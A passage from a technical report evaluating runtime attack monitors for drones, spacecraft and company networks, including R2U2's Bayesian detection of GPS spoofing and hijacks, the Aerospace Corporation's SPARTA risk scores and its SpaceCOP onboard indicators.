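C means that the drone has just received a command to change a setting, ∧ means "and", and ♦[0,1200] means "at some point within the next 1,200 steps", or four minutes. The formula is true if a minute of oscillation begins within four minutes of the command. The published version has another □ in front, which would literally require a new command at every step. The plotted verdict switches on and off during the flight, so the monitor evidently checks the formula without that □ at each step.

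The combination is stronger evidence than either event alone because causes other than an attack rarely produce both. Suppose operators send a command to change a setting on one flight in 20, and turbulence causes a minute of oscillation on one in 50. A monitor for the command alone would raise a false alarm on 5% of flights, and a monitor for oscillation alone on 2%. If the two events are independent, both occur on 0.1% of flights, and the oscillation follows the command within four minutes even less often.

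The drawback is that the monitor misses attacks with only one of the two signs. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) lists disturbing the gyroscopes with loud sound among the threats to drones. Such an attack could make the aircraft oscillate without the attacker sending any command.

In the simulation, the attacker set the pitch gain extremely high at about step 2,800, and the nose began to swing slowly up and down. The attacker restored the gain at about step 5,100. At step 5,900, a bad damping setting caused a smaller, faster oscillation. Separate formulas for slow and fast oscillations detected the two attacks without the Bayesian network.

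Moosbrugger and colleagues don't report a detection time, but the formulas imply a minimum, because the slow oscillation had to last 60 seconds and the fast one 40 seconds before the verdict could be certain. The slow oscillation lasted long enough because the bad gain stayed in place for over seven minutes. A real aircraft might break up before the alarm.

The 2017 version of the formula also has a weakness that the 2015 version lacks. It requires a command and a long oscillation within the same 400 seconds, but the command doesn't have to come first. If turbulence shakes the aircraft and the operator then changes a gain to steady it, those two events can satisfy the formula.

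### Four warnings during a hijack

For the second attack, the researchers connected another ground station to the simulated drone. The attacker first sent many malformed messages, as someone might while trying to find the right channel or protocol version. The attacker then requested the drone's settings and waypoints. Finally, the attacker flooded the link with orders to fly to a new location and changed the drone's home position to that location.

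Four rules provided the evidence. They limited the average rates of malformed messages, navigation commands and commands that are suspicious when repeated, and banned certain commands outright in flight. The rule for malformed messages looked back over 100 seconds and the others over 60. The published run went like this:

| Step | Time | What changed | Probability of attack | Probability that the link is healthy |
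|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | No warnings | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 550 | 110 s | Many malformed messages | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 980 | 196 s | Too many repeated commands | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1,060 | 212 s | A command banned in flight | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1,280 | 256 s | The malformed-message warning expires | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 280 s | A flood of navigation commands | 0.95 | About 0.99 |

Malformed messages alone mainly suggested a bad radio link. When suspicious commands followed, an attack became a better explanation for the malformed messages, so the probability of an attack rose and confidence in the link recovered. Simply counting warnings would not distinguish an attack from a bad link.

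The probability of an attack reached 0.98 about 100 seconds after the first warning and 68 seconds before the flood. It then fell to 0.40, because the malformed messages had dropped out of the 100-second window, and stayed there until the flood began. At steps 1,510 and 1,570 it fell again as two other warnings expired. The rule for navigation commands covers the previous 60 seconds, so its warning must still have been active at both times.

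An attacker could exploit this by waiting a few minutes between steps. Longer windows would help, but they would also connect more unrelated events. Once the probability has passed some threshold, it would probably be better to keep an alarm on until the operator clears it.

The probabilities are also less informative than they look because the network's starting probability of an attack is 50%. A result of 0.98 therefore means that the evidence multiplied the odds of an attack by 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49. If attackers target only one flight in 1,000, the same evidence gives odds of 49 to 999, or a probability of about 5%. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, and a network avoids it only if its starting probabilities are realistic.

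An early alarm would be valuable because the operator had almost no way to recover the drone. The attacker's flood immediately overwrote every correction, and an order to return home would have sent the drone to the attacker. The researchers found no simple way to prevent the hijack other than deliberately crashing the drone. With 68 seconds' warning, the drone could perhaps have stopped accepting commands from the second station, if it could tell the stations apart.

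### False GPS signals

In the third attack, the DragonEye was flying south-south-west towards a waypoint when false GPS signals gradually shifted its apparent position. Its GPS readings showed it still on course while it veered towards a place the attacker had chosen.

The drone can't directly measure its true position, so R2U2 compared two estimates of it. The flight software continually combines GPS positions with data from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which are noisy but unaffected by false radio signals. Four observers checked how far the two sources disagreed north-south and east-west, using a lower and a higher threshold in each direction. Crossing the higher threshold counted as stronger evidence of an attack.

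The spoofing began at step 2,000. The disagreement grew, the observers raised warnings, and the network gave a high probability of spoofing during the attack. The paper doesn't give the time this took or the order in which the four thresholds were crossed.

If the inertial estimate strays too far from the GPS position, the flight software resets it to the GPS position. When the GPS signal is false, this discards the better estimate. It would presumably also make the attack harder to detect, by shrinking the disagreement that the observers rely on.

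The network for this attack included only one possible cause, spoofing. The researchers acknowledge that poor GPS coverage in mountains or cities could produce similar disagreements, and that further evidence, such as changes in signal strength, would help. They left signal strength to future work because their simulation did not reproduce it realistically.

### Spoofing or a broken receiver?

A network with several possible causes could use that further evidence. In this invented example, a drone's GPS position suddenly jumps, and a moment later the signals from all satellites become unusually strong. The table gives the probability of each cause before and after these observations:

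| Cause | At the start | Chance of a jump | After the jump | Chance of stronger signals | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% | 70% | 61.4% |
| Receiver failure | 1% | 40% | 72.9% | 5% | 35.1% |
| Neither | 98.9% | 0.1% | 18.0% | 2% | 3.5% |

The network applies Bayes' theorem to each cause. For spoofing after the jump, this gives

0.001 × 0.5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.989 × 0.001) ≈ 0.091.

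The jump makes spoofing 91 times as probable as before, but receiver failure remains the most probable explanation because it was ten times as common to begin with. Adding the evidence of stronger signals makes spoofing more probable than receiver failure. The calculation assumes that, for any given cause, a jump makes stronger signals neither more nor less likely.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If 1% of flights in a region were spoofed instead of 0.1%, the same two observations would give a 94% probability of spoofing. Such regions exist. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that GPS spoofing interfered with US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border.

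*Active Bayesian Inference* uses a similar calculation to choose a response. The method keeps a probability that each sensor is under attack, updates it with alerts from anomaly detectors, and disables sensors that appear compromised so that the vehicle can still estimate its position. If it is unclear whether a sensor is compromised, the method tests that sensor.

### Why runtime events don't identify an attacker

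Moosbrugger and colleagues stress that a suspicious input alone does not identify an attack. They argue that they can tell an attack from an unusual but legitimate command when matching abnormal behaviour follows the input.

One of their examples shows that seeing a dangerous command followed by a disastrous effect isn't quite enough to establish an attack. In 2000, the pilot of a Predator drone accidentally sent a command that erased the drone's flight settings and radio frequencies in midair. The drone crashed, at a loss of $3.7 million. The sequence is good evidence that the command caused the crash, but not of who sent it or why.

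A drone that receives strange commands has to respond according to their cause, unlike an overloaded car, which can respond the same way whatever the cause. If an attacker is sending the commands, the drone should ignore them, but if the operator is struggling with a poor link, ignoring them could make things worse. Schumann and colleagues point out that operators sometimes protect drones against attacks on the command link by making them refuse all outside commands, which also stops the operator from recovering them. The cause is even harder to determine in orbit, where nobody can inspect the hardware.

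Comparing the data at both ends of a communication link can help tell an attack from a fault. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) shows mathematically that a fault affects the data at both ends in the same way, while an attack on the link makes them differ. For a drone, this suggests comparing the commands the operator sent with those the drone received. In the hijack, the drone would have received thousands of commands that the operator never sent. In the Predator crash, the two records would presumably have matched. The comparison needs a trustworthy way to bring the two records together, and it wouldn't expose a malicious operator.

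*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) tested separate fault and attack detectors on a simulated drone. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the control commands and removes the resulting movement from the sensor readings. In a replay attack, old readings replace the current ones. The results were:

| What happened | Fault detector | Attack detector |
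|---|---|---|
| Fault | Alarm | No alarm |
| Covert attack | No alarm | Alarm |
| Fault and covert attack | Alarm | Alarm |
| Fault and replay attack | No alarm | Alarm |

In the last case, the old readings hid the fault. An attack alarm therefore doesn't mean that the aircraft is otherwise sound.

Software logs can also help distinguish faults from attacks. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that physical measurements alone can't do this accurately. They combined measurements with software logs in five case studies of small-scale energy systems, covering false data, system faults and memory corruption. The analysis is only partly automatic, so it seems better suited to investigating an incident than to responding in flight.

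### How well the DragonEye monitors were tested

Most of the DragonEye tests ran in a software simulation or on the aircraft's real flight computer in a laboratory. The researchers tuned the monitors by trial and error on several test flights, some of which included harmless events meant to provoke false alarms. They then published one demonstration for each attack but no detection or false alarm rates, so the results show that the monitors can work but not how often they would.

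The researchers' time was a tighter limit than the board's capacity. The serial connection could carry 16,720 true-or-false signals in each time step, and the experiments used 128 inputs. Writing the formulas or models took about ten hours per attack, and setting up and running the simulations took another 25 to 45. The researchers called this manual work a major bottleneck. A team with a few hundred hours could cover only a handful of attacks, so the lack of any ranking is more serious.

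### What became of R2U2

*R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) lists deployments on two NASA drones, a humanoid robot, a sounding rocket, a small satellite and the control software of a planned lunar space station. Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues also integrated R2U2 into a system for managing drone traffic. These projects show that R2U2 can run on real machines with little computing power. But they mostly checked whether the machines met their requirements, and provide little evidence of how well R2U2 detects attackers.

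Later work also made the monitor more reliable. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and proved its logical operators correct. While writing the proofs, they found several mistakes in earlier versions. One mistake made a queue with room for a single verdict always appear empty, so the next part of the formula never received the verdict. They also changed the "until" operator to report as soon as it has enough information, which leaves more time to respond.

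The *Overview* on R2U2's website now describes R2U2 as a tool that takes a temporal-logic specification and a stream of data and returns a stream of verdicts. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones warn that its usefulness depends heavily on correct configuration. Their Playground, a website where engineers can step through a formula one moment at a time, could help catch mistakes such as the missing order in the oscillation formula.

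### Slow drift and badly timed commands

Recent research describes GPS spoofing attacks that the DragonEye monitors could easily miss. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that detectors that compare sensor readings with the drone's predicted motion respond well to sudden jumps but miss a slow drift until the error is large. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences ignore false offsets of up to 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be just as large. That is often safe for a single drone, but in a tight swarm an error of a few metres could cause a collision.

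Lower thresholds would catch slow drift earlier but cause more false alarms, so it makes sense to look for a different sign of spoofing. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) uses the signal-strength data that ordinary receivers report. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so tilting the antenna changes their signals by different amounts. False signals from a single transmitter all come from one direction, so they don't show this pattern. The method needs no special antenna and doesn't depend on how far the false position has moved.

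The other kind of attack uses valid commands at the wrong time. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in how a drone received new flight plans over MAVLink. The ground station announces how many waypoints it will send, and the drone should request them one by one and accept the plan only when it has them all. Data left over from an earlier flight could cause the drone to accept the plan with fewer, and then fly a mixture of old and new waypoints. Its flight would still look physically normal.

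Amorim and colleagues class R2U2 as a physics-based monitor and say such monitors can't detect these attacks. This is a little unfair, since R2U2 also reads commands, but none of its published drone formulas checks the steps of a flight-plan upload. Their own monitor sits between the ground station and the drone. It stores the announced number of waypoints and which one comes next, and forwards only messages that fit. Unlike R2U2, it can stop a bad message before the drone acts on it. It could even block commands from a malicious employee at the ground station, if they broke the expected sequence.

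Other researchers train software on flight data to recognize attacks. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) notes that these methods need large datasets and are sensitive to sensor noise. *A Survey of Security Challenges* adds that representative examples of spoofing are scarce and that these detectors are hard to validate in real flight.

Attacks have been tested more convincingly in the real world than defences. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer a yacht and a small drone. Amorim and colleagues tested their monitor in a flight simulator, where it ran about four times as fast as its predecessor. The *Dual Detection Framework* results come from a simplified mathematical model of an aircraft. Neither test shows how many false alarms to expect on an ordinary flight with wind, poor reception and occasional operator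 mistakes.

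## Spacecraft: from the fifty highest-scored techniques to onboard detection

Unlike the DragonEye researchers, the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded US research centre, ranked attacks before choosing which ones to monitor. Its experts scored about 190 ways to attack a spacecraft or its ground systems. Its engineers then tried the fifty highest-scored attacks on simulated spacecraft, recorded nearly 200 signs of attack, and built a monitor called SpaceCOP that looks for about thirty of those signs.

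This project is one of the few that have gone from a ranking to a working monitor. Its weak points are that the experts published no reasons for individual scores, and the engineers have published no figures on how often SpaceCOP detects attacks or raises false alarms.

### A catalogue of attacks on spacecraft

The ranking covers the entries in SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis), a public catalogue that Aerospace launched in October 2022. SPARTA follows the design of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as getting into the spacecraft. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. For example, SPARTA lists the technique "spoofing" under the tactic "execution". One of its sub-techniques is "time spoof", in which an attacker gives the spacecraft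 a false time.

The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA User Guide* explains that the catalogue includes attacks that are only theoretically possible and others that people have carried out in laboratories, hacking workshops and exercises in orbit. An entry is therefore not evidence that a real attacker has used the technique.

### How a technique gets its score

Aerospace added risk scores to the catalogue in August 2023. The Aerospace Corporation's *Notional Risk Scores* gives each technique three scores, one for each level of system criticality:

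- **high:** military, intelligence and other critical systems;
- **medium:** civil, scientific, weather and commercial systems;
- **low:** academic and research systems.

Experts grade likelihood from 1 to 5 based on how motivated an attacker would be, how difficult the technique is, and how capable the attacker must be. They divide capability into seven tiers, from amateurs who run other people's tools to the most capable states. They assume attackers are more motivated to target more critical systems. They also grade consequence from 1 to 5, based on effects such as loss of control, financial cost and harm to national security.

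A NASA risk matrix then turns the two grades into a score from 1 to 25. The score is not the product of the grades. Instead, each cell has its own rank, and the published scores fit this arrangement:

| Consequence | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 12 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| **4** | 9 | 14 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| **3** | 5 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
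| **2** | 3 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Scores up to 10 are low, 11 to 19 medium, and 20 or more high. Consequence has more weight than likelihood, as in NIST's matrix. An unlikely catastrophe scores 12 and a near-certain nuisance scores 7, whereas multiplying the likelihood and consequence grades would give both a 5.

Here are some of the published scores:

| Technique or sub-technique | High criticality | Medium criticality | Low criticality |
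|---|---|---|---|
| Time spoof | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Malicious commands through a valid ground station | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Rootkit (software that hides an intruder) | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Interception of the downlink | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Overflowing the audit log | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Attack by a rogue spacecraft | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The scores for a time spoof follow the top row of the matrix from right to left. The spoof's consequence apparently stays at 5 at every level of criticality, and only its likelihood falls. A rogue spacecraft already has the lowest likelihood, so its score can't fall further.

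The Aerospace Corporation acknowledges that the scores are subjective and offers them as a starting point. It expects each mission's team to adjust them for the mission's design, its existing defences and what the team knows about its adversaries.

Records of real attacks could help check the likelihood grades. *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector by searching Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. But the space sector includes much more than spacecraft, and these sources probably over-represent attacks that someone wanted to boast about. Testing the grades would also require identifying the technique used in each attack.

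### Which fifty?

The scores alone don't determine which techniques belong in the top fifty. In the published table, at high criticality, 22 entries score 25 and another 35 score 24, so only 28 of those 35 fit. *Hacking Space to Defend It* (Tinney and Bailey, 2025) describes how Aerospace used the list, but doesn't explain how the team broke the tie or which level of criticality it used.

The criticality level changes the order of the entries as well as their scores. At high criticality, the 35 entries that score 24 rank above six that score 23. At medium criticality, the 35 fall to 21 and the six fall only to 22, so the six move ahead. The six would therefore make the top fifty for a medium-criticality spacecraft, such as a weather satellite, but not for a high-criticality one, such as a spy satellite.

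Five of those six entries involve intercepting radio signals, which no monitor on the spacecraft can detect, just as the delivery robot could not detect someone recording its radio traffic. An onboard monitor also cannot detect some techniques that score 24, such as learning which cryptographic algorithms a spacecraft uses or breaking into its developer's computers.

Grouping the scores into low, medium and high doesn't narrow the choice much either, because at high criticality 99 of the 190 scored entries fall in the high group. Strandberg and colleagues had the same difficulty with attacks on cars.

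The Aerospace Corporation has since ranked its countermeasures by a method closer to what a designer of monitors needs. It says the method considers how many techniques a countermeasure mitigates, how risky those techniques are, whether the countermeasure is feasible on a spacecraft, and what it costs. A similar ranking of the 200 indicators would help a mission decide which to implement first.

### Would the scores have stopped the Terra intrusion?

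In 2008, an intruder gained control of Terra, a NASA satellite that observes the Earth's climate. The operators noticed interference that lasted more than two minutes in June and more than nine minutes in October. Investigators concluded that the intruder could have commanded the satellite but did nothing further. One report traced the entry to an internet connection at a commercial ground station on Svalbard, in Norway, but the station's operator found no sign of a break-in.

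Ear, Bailey and Xu (2024), in *Towards Principled Risk Scores for Space Cyber Risk Management*, used this case to test the scores. They followed the steps that an analyst could have taken before the attack:

1. They chose five techniques that an attacker might use to take over the satellite, disrupt reception at the ground station or falsify the sensor data. The first two aims came from the real intrusion, and the third was hypothetical.
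2. They rated every affected part of the mission as highly critical and looked up the scores. Two of the techniques came from ATT&CK and had none, so they had to grade these themselves.
3. They assumed that the attacker was a highly capable state. For this reason they raised the likelihood of a compromised ground system from 4 to 5, which increases its score from 24 to 25.
4. They decided to tolerate medium risks but not high ones. Four techniques came out high, including all those they had taken from the real intrusion.
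5. They selected countermeasures for the four, such as restricting the satellite's command system to essential functions.

Ear and colleagues concluded that the attack could have been prevented. This is weak evidence for the scores because they did the test in hindsight. They started from the techniques that the intruder appeared to have used, whereas an analyst working before 2008 would have had to pick them out of the whole catalogue. About half of the catalogue's entries have high scores at this level of criticality, so three entries chosen at random would all have high scores about one time in seven.

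Their choice of high criticality makes less difference. Under Aerospace's definitions, a scientific satellite like Terra has medium criticality. The three SPARTA techniques would then have base scores of 24, 21 and 21, which are still high.

Removing unneeded functions from the satellite is a more doubtful countermeasure. It limits what an intruder can do, but one who controls a legitimate ground station can still misuse the remaining functions by sending the same essential commands as the operators.

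One of the three researchers, Brandon Bailey, helped build SPARTA, so the favourable result calls for some caution, but his involvement makes the paper's criticisms more credible. The first criticism is that Aerospace doesn't justify its experts' grades, so a mission team that wants to adjust a likelihood of 4 can't tell what the experts assumed. The second is that the method still requires a lot of expertise, since analysts have to choose the relevant techniques, the tolerable level of risk and the countermeasures themselves.

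The third criticism matters most for choosing monitors. The scores treat each technique separately, but most attacks are chains of techniques. To take over Terra, the intruder had to enter the ground station's network, then reach the command system, then command the satellite. Suppose the first step has a 0.2 chance of success, and each later step has a 0.5 chance once the step before it has succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A likelihood grade for the last step could refer to the 0.5 chance of that step succeeding once the others have, or to the 0.05 chance of the whole attack succeeding, and the resulting scores would be very different.

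Scoring each technique separately also hides the steps that many attacks share. If ten attack chains all require changing the same table in memory, a monitor on that table can interrupt all ten, even if changing the table has only a medium score. Attack trees like the one for the railway bridge show these shared steps.

Ear and colleagues recommend that future scores cover whole missions, include a measure of their uncertainty, and be validated against real data or attack experiments.

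### Fifty attacks and 200 indicators

Bailey told a conference that engineers at Aerospace next ran the top fifty attacks against "flat sats", which are sets of real spacecraft hardware in a laboratory, and against digital twins, which simulate a spacecraft and its software (Via Satellite, 2025). They used the logs to compile a list of almost 200 kinds of behaviour that could reveal an attack. Aerospace published these indicators of behaviour in April 2025, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

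The indicators differ from the indicators of compromise that many security teams use. An indicator of compromise is a known trace of a known attack, such as the name of a malicious program, and finding one is strong evidence of an intrusion. An indicator of behaviour is something unusual that the spacecraft does, so it can also reveal a new attack, but it only suggests that one is under way. The indicators fall into ten categories:

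| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Commands | A legitimate command arrives at an unexpected time |
| Cryptographic keys | Someone tries to log in with an expired key |
| Communications | Traffic exceeds the capacity of the link |
| Authentication and radio signals | A signal is abnormally strong |
| Satellite navigation and time | The clock jumps |
| Memory | Many writes to permanent memory occur in a short time |
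| Watchdog timers and registers | The timer that restarts a frozen computer is off |
| Software integrity | An update begins that nobody scheduled |
| Sensors and system resources | A sensor reports false values |
| Stored data | Files disappear without authorization |

Some of these are precursors and others are effects. An attempt to use an expired key may come long before any harm, but a burst of writes to permanent memory could mean that malicious software is already erasing it.

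Aerospace wrote the indicators in STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats. In plain notation, the indicator for the clock is

component = time controller AND time change ≠ expected time change.

This indicator is a template. An engineer on each mission has to find the data that shows the time change, decide what change to expect, and choose how much deviation to allow. Most of the other indicators contain similar placeholders, such as "expected time" or "safe threshold".

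Some templates also need correcting. One indicator describes a legitimate command whose parameters exceed a safe limit, but the pattern published by the Aerospace Corporation also requires the command to go to an unexpected subsystem. Taken literally, the pattern would not match an attacker's command for a dangerous torque from a reaction wheel (one of the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft), because that command goes where such commands normally go. The pattern also covers only values above the limit, so it could miss a value that is dangerously low.

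### When a valid command is an attack

Bad parameters matter because encryption and authentication don't check them. As Bailey and Tinney (2026) point out in *SpaceCOP*, a properly authenticated command can still be harmful. An attacker who has taken over a ground station can send correctly signed commands to fire the thrusters at the wrong time or switch off a protection. The delivery robot's login monitor had the same limitation.

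Operators could look for the effects of such commands in telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to the ground. Bailey and Tinney give four reasons why this may fail:

- the attack can happen while the spacecraft is out of contact;
- the spacecraft may not send down the relevant data, such as a list of running programs;
- the attacker may control the ground system that displays the telemetry;
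- the damage may happen faster than an operator can respond.

A monitor on the spacecraft avoids the first two problems, though it still has to get its alerts to someone if it can't respond by itself. It also has an advantage over monitors on office computers because spacecraft mostly follow a plan, so an unscheduled command or an unfamiliar program stands out.

Normal behavior still changes during a mission. Bailey and Tinney note that a command can be harmless in one operating mode and catastrophic in another. A long thruster burn is expected while the spacecraft is moving into its orbit, but could ruin the mission a year later. They therefore recommend rules that account for the spacecraft's current mode and phase, and limits that adapt over its life.

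### What SpaceCOP watches

SpaceCOP (Space Cyber Orbital Protection) is Aerospace's onboard monitor. Its open version runs as an application inside NASA's core Flight System, a free software framework that many spacecraft use. For the first experiment, Tinney and Bailey ran it in a NASA simulator. It checks:

- commands and sensor states, including unknown messages and possible floods;
- requests that programs make to the operating system;
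- new programs, and their use of processor time and memory;
- changes to important files, and free storage space;
- jumps in the clock.

Tinney and Bailey report that SpaceCOP did not overwhelm the system's resources. The result is encouraging, but an ordinary computer running a simulator may have far more capacity than an old flight processor.

The program detects about 30 of the 200 indicators. Tinney and Bailey don't explain how they chose these 30, so this second selection is harder to assess than the first. The functions they list mostly concern software and commands, and they don't mention measuring radio signals, although jamming of satellite navigation scores 25 and the published indicators include signal strength and noise. SpaceCOP might notice such jamming indirectly, for example if the clock jumps, but it doesn't seem to monitor the jamming itself.

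### A clock that jumps by more than five seconds

The clock rule shows the whole process for one technique, time spoofing, which has the highest possible score. The engineers attacked a simulated spacecraft's clock, recorded what happened, wrote the indicator, turned it into a rule and tested the rule on a flat sat.

The rule works like this:

1. When SpaceCOP starts, it reads the clock and stores the time.
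2. At the next check, it reads the clock again and compares the new time with the stored one.
3. If they differ by more than the threshold, initially five seconds, it reports an unexpected change.
4. It stores the new time and repeats from step 2.

In effect, it raises an alarm when

|current time − previous time| > 5 seconds.

Suppose SpaceCOP checks once a second, and an attacker moves the clock forward by 30 seconds between the second and third checks:

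| Check | Clock, in seconds | Change since last check | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | None yet | No |
| 2 | 1,001 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1,032 | 31 | Yes |
| 4 | 1,033 | 1 | No |

The rule detects the jump immediately but raises the alarm only once. By the fourth check, the false time has become the reference, so the clock looks normal even though it is still 30 seconds fast.

An attacker can also move the clock gradually. If it gains three extra seconds between checks, each reading differs from the last by four seconds, which is below the threshold. After an hour the clock is three hours fast, and commands stored for a particular time run three hours early. The same weakness lets slow GPS spoofing evade monitors on drones.

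A better rule would compare the clock with a second one that the attacker can't easily adjust, and raise an alarm when the total disagreement exceeds a limit. Some of Aerospace's other indicators are closer to this rule. One compares the satellite-navigation time with an independently kept time, and another counts commands that adjust the clock.

Operators can change the threshold by command, which is useful if five seconds proves too strict for a particular spacecraft. But an attacker who controls the ground station could also raise the threshold to a year and then move the clock freely. SpaceCOP should therefore probably report every change to its own settings.

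Events other than attacks can also trigger the rule. Bailey and Tinney list a drifting oscillator, a fault in the navigation receiver and a bad time update. A legitimate correction of ten seconds would also raise an alarm, unless the rule accounted for corrections scheduled by the operators. Similarly, either radiation or an attacker could corrupt a sensor reading. SpaceCOP sends an alert with some context and leaves the operators to determine the cause, whereas R2U2 used a Bayesian network to estimate it.

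### Can real spacecraft supply the data?

An indicator is useful only if the spacecraft records what it refers to. After the clock rule worked, Tinney and Bailey checked whether the other indicators matched the telemetry that real satellites produce. They started with 436,230 telemetry mnemonics, the short names engineers give to measurements such as a battery's voltage, and removed duplicates to leave 92,450. Software that compares meanings then found 90,598 matches between these names and the indicators.

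If each match involves a different mnemonic, 98% of the telemetry names match an indicator. This doesn't show that nearly all the indicators have data, because all the matches could in principle involve only half of them. The roughly 200 indicators average about 450 matches each, so the software may also be matching names too loosely. Tinney and Bailey give no figure for how many of the matches are correct.

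They don't treat the matches as proof that detection works. Each satellite uses only a small part of the full list, so they built a tool that finds the matches relevant to a given satellite and drafts rules from them. The tool could save engineers a lot of work, but someone would still have to check the rules and set the limits.

Some indicators need data that telemetry seldom contains, such as requests to the operating system. SpaceCOP reads these requests through its own addition to the kernel, so a mission can't get the same result by matching telemetry names. According to Via Satellite, Ernest Wong of DHS said that telemetry-based methods miss too many attacks, which was a reason to develop onboard detection.

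### Detection before the next contact

Tinney and Bailey next tested SpaceCOP against malicious software. They wrote Blackout, a rogue flight application that an attacker could hide in a supplier's code or an update. Blackout gives the attacker full control of the operating system and can move files to and from the spacecraft. They also tested SpaceCOP against ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays. SpaceCOP detected the malicious programs, the commands they ran, and the changed and deleted files.

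The alerts may still arrive too late to help. Suppose ransomware takes five minutes to disable a satellite that won't contact the ground for another forty. Even if SpaceCOP detects the attack within a second, the operators won't see the alert until 35 minutes after the satellite is disabled. An attacker who knows the satellite's orbit can time the attack to begin at the start of such a gap.

Blackout also exposes a weakness in where SpaceCOP runs, because a program with full control of the operating system could presumably stop a monitor on the same system or alter its alerts. Aerospace has a second, closed-source version of SpaceCOP that runs in a separate environment and is meant to keep working in such cases. R2U2 had similar protection because it ran on a separate board.

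Bailey and Tinney argue that spacecraft will have to respond to attacks without waiting for instructions from the ground, by blocking commands, isolating components or switching to a safe configuration. They want this response to work with the existing fault management system, which handles hardware and software failures, because the two could otherwise issue conflicting commands. They also warn that the acceptable level of risk has to be set for each mission before a program may block commands or remove files by itself.

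An automatic response to an alarm can itself help an attacker. Many spacecraft react to serious trouble by entering safe mode, where they stop most activities and wait for instructions. Some relax their security in this mode so that operators can regain control. SPARTA's entries for gaining access during safe mode and for exploiting the mode's reduced protections both score 24 at high criticality. If every alarm sent the spacecraft into safe mode, an attacker could trigger one deliberately and then exploit the weaker protections. A narrower response, such as rejecting the suspicious command, would often be safer.

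### The missing error rates

Tinney and Bailey say they tested the indicators under normal and hostile conditions to reduce false alarms, but they give no detection rate or false alarm rate in either presentation. They showed that SpaceCOP can detect particular attacks, as the DragonEye researchers did for R2U2. The attacks came from the same organization and catalogue as the indicators, so SpaceCOP would probably do worse against an attacker who had never seen the catalogue or the indicators.

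The false alarm rate would have to be extremely low. Suppose each of thirty rules runs once a second. Together they make

30 × 86,400 = 2,592,000

checks a day. To keep false alarms to one a day, no more than about one check in 2.6 million may go wrong. The predictability of spacecraft should help, but only a long test could show whether it helps enough.

Bailey and Tinney have added to SpaceCOP an early version of a detector that may make false alarms harder to control. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal messages and reproduce unusual ones poorly. Each type of message has its own network, which keeps the networks simple and can show which value was abnormal. In the laboratory, they trained the networks on data from a script of normal behaviour. A real mission includes repairs, ageing parts and changes of plan that a script could easily leave out, and the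 networks might flag all of these as anomalies.

In November 2025, DHS and Aerospace asked satellite operators to volunteer for tests on real spacecraft. An operator could run SpaceCOP for a year with automatic responses turned off and investigate every alert. Since attacks are rare, this would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate even if none occurred. To measure detection, an independent team could attack a flat sat with techniques that the developers had not seen. Bailey and Tinney announced that SpaceCOP's open-source version would be released at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in August 2026, so that others could test it and try to break it.

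## Company networks: ranking techniques by frequency, position and detectability

Companies record far more attacks than the operators of rovers or spacecraft do, so they can rank techniques by how often attackers use them. In 2022, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at the US non-profit MITRE, published a formula for ranking techniques. A technique scores higher if defenders have seen it often and recently, if it connects many other techniques, and if defenders know many ways to detect or prevent it.

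Including detectability addresses a weakness of the spacecraft ranking, which placed some techniques near the top even though no onboard monitor could detect them. But the formula leaves out damage and false alarms, and its data are biased towards techniques that security products already detect well.

### From hundreds of techniques to ten

The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real intruders have used. SPARTA copied ATT&CK's design for spacecraft. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for company systems lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

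The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* starts from the premise that nobody can defend against every ATT&CK technique. Users enter their company's operating systems, security controls and monitoring into a web calculator, which lists ten techniques to tackle first. The Center warns that its data were "hardly perfect" and that the list is only a starting point.

### How often, and how recently

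The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* defines three components: prevalence, choke point and actionability. Prevalence adds up the sightings of a technique, giving old ones less weight:

prevalence = w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ).

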